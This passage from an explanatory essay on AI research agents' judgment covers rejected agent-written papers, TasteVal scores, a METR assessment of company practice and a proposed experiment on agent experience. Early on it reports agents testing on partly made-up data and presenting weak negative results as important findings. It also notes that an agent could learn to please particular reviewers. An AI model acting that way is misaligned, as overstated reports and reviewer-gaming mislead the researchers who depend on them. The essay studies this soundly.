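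The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors but tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up. They presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They spent less than half of the money available for model calls.

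Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents had enough information to see that the project was failing, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and didn't start something better.

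This need not conflict with the Station study, where agents did better when the system stopped them from changing direction. The agents in both studies tended to drop a hard question early and then work on an easier one. Forcing an agent to persist helps if it is about to drop the hard question, but could make things worse if it has already moved to the easier one. Good judgment about stopping requires knowing which of these is happening.

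Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human experts, but it also produced both rejected papers. TasteVal gives the Researcher a precise goal and a score after each attempt, whereas the agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer. The set-ups also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the drop in TasteVal scores when the scoring method was hidden.

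Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew they were reviewing AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and found nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold is less likely to have caused them. Neither model had any experience of earlier projects beyond what was in its training, whereas the human authors had spent months on these questions. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap an agent could close with practice.

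### Who sets the agenda at AI companies

AI companies have strong reasons to let agents make research decisions if the agents do it well. Kanke cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names the four as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used those models.

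This finding is direct evidence of what companies did, but only indirect evidence of what the agents could do. A company might keep people in charge of its budget for safety or accountability even if an agent would choose better. The assessment also covered only mid-February to mid-March 2026, before the release of the models that did best on TasteVal. It can't show whether experience improves an agent's decisions, since it found no case of an agent making them.

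### The same agent with and without a history

The missing experiment would give one agent a history of many projects, leave an identical agent without one, and compare their choices in a new field. A small version is already possible with TasteVal. A model could take notes while working through seven of the eight tasks and then attempt the eighth, repeating the process so that each task comes last once. But this test would be imprecise. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared two ways of running Opus 4.8 on all eight tasks, with six runs of each task, the ratio between them was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. If the estimated effect of notes from other tasks were about as uncertain, the notes would have to improve taste by roughly 60% for the test to detect it.

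This version would also leave out the choice of problem. A fuller experiment could combine parts of the existing studies:

1. Make three copies of an agent with the same base model and tools. The first gets no history. The second completes 50 projects in several fields and keeps whatever notes, code or changed weights it wants. The third spends the same amount of computing on a single project.
2. Move all three to a field that none of the projects covered, such as from language processing and optimisation to the analysis of protein data.
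3. Give each copy the same recent papers and the same budget. It decides which question to pursue, proposes experiments, predicts the results, divides the budget among them, and decides when to stop.
4. Have a fixed coding agent carry out the experiments, as in TasteVal, so that a copy can't do better just by writing better code.
5. Run a random sample of the experiments that each copy rejected, and continue some of the projects that it abandoned. Otherwise nobody would know what it missed.
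6. Ask researchers in the new field to rate the results without telling them which copy produced them.

The third copy tests whether one long run is enough. If it chose as well as the copy with 50 projects, variety would matter less than the statistical argument implies. The experiment would also need the earlier controls for generic advice, irrelevant memories and total compute.

The people who rate the final results should not be the ones who gave feedback during the earlier projects. Otherwise, an agent could learn what those reviewers like and do well with them in any field, much as a model trained on citations can learn what is popular.

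Prediction, choice and stopping should have separate scores, because a history could improve one and not the others. Suppose the copy without a history gives the experiments that succeed an average success probability of 55%, and the experienced copy gives them 70% without giving the failures a higher probability. If both copies still rank the best experiment first in 38% of cases, the history has improved prediction but not choice.

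The test would have to be much larger than rTaste. If experience raised the share of best first choices from 38% to 48%, researchers would need about 380 independent sets of proposals from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kanke had 83 sets in total. Using the same papers for every copy could reduce the number, but papers from one field tend to resemble each other, so the test should cover several new fields. At rTaste's average cost of about $15 for a single agent's set, 380 sets from each of the three copies would cost about $17,500. That doesn't include the 50 earlier projects or the human reviewers' time, which would probably cost far more.
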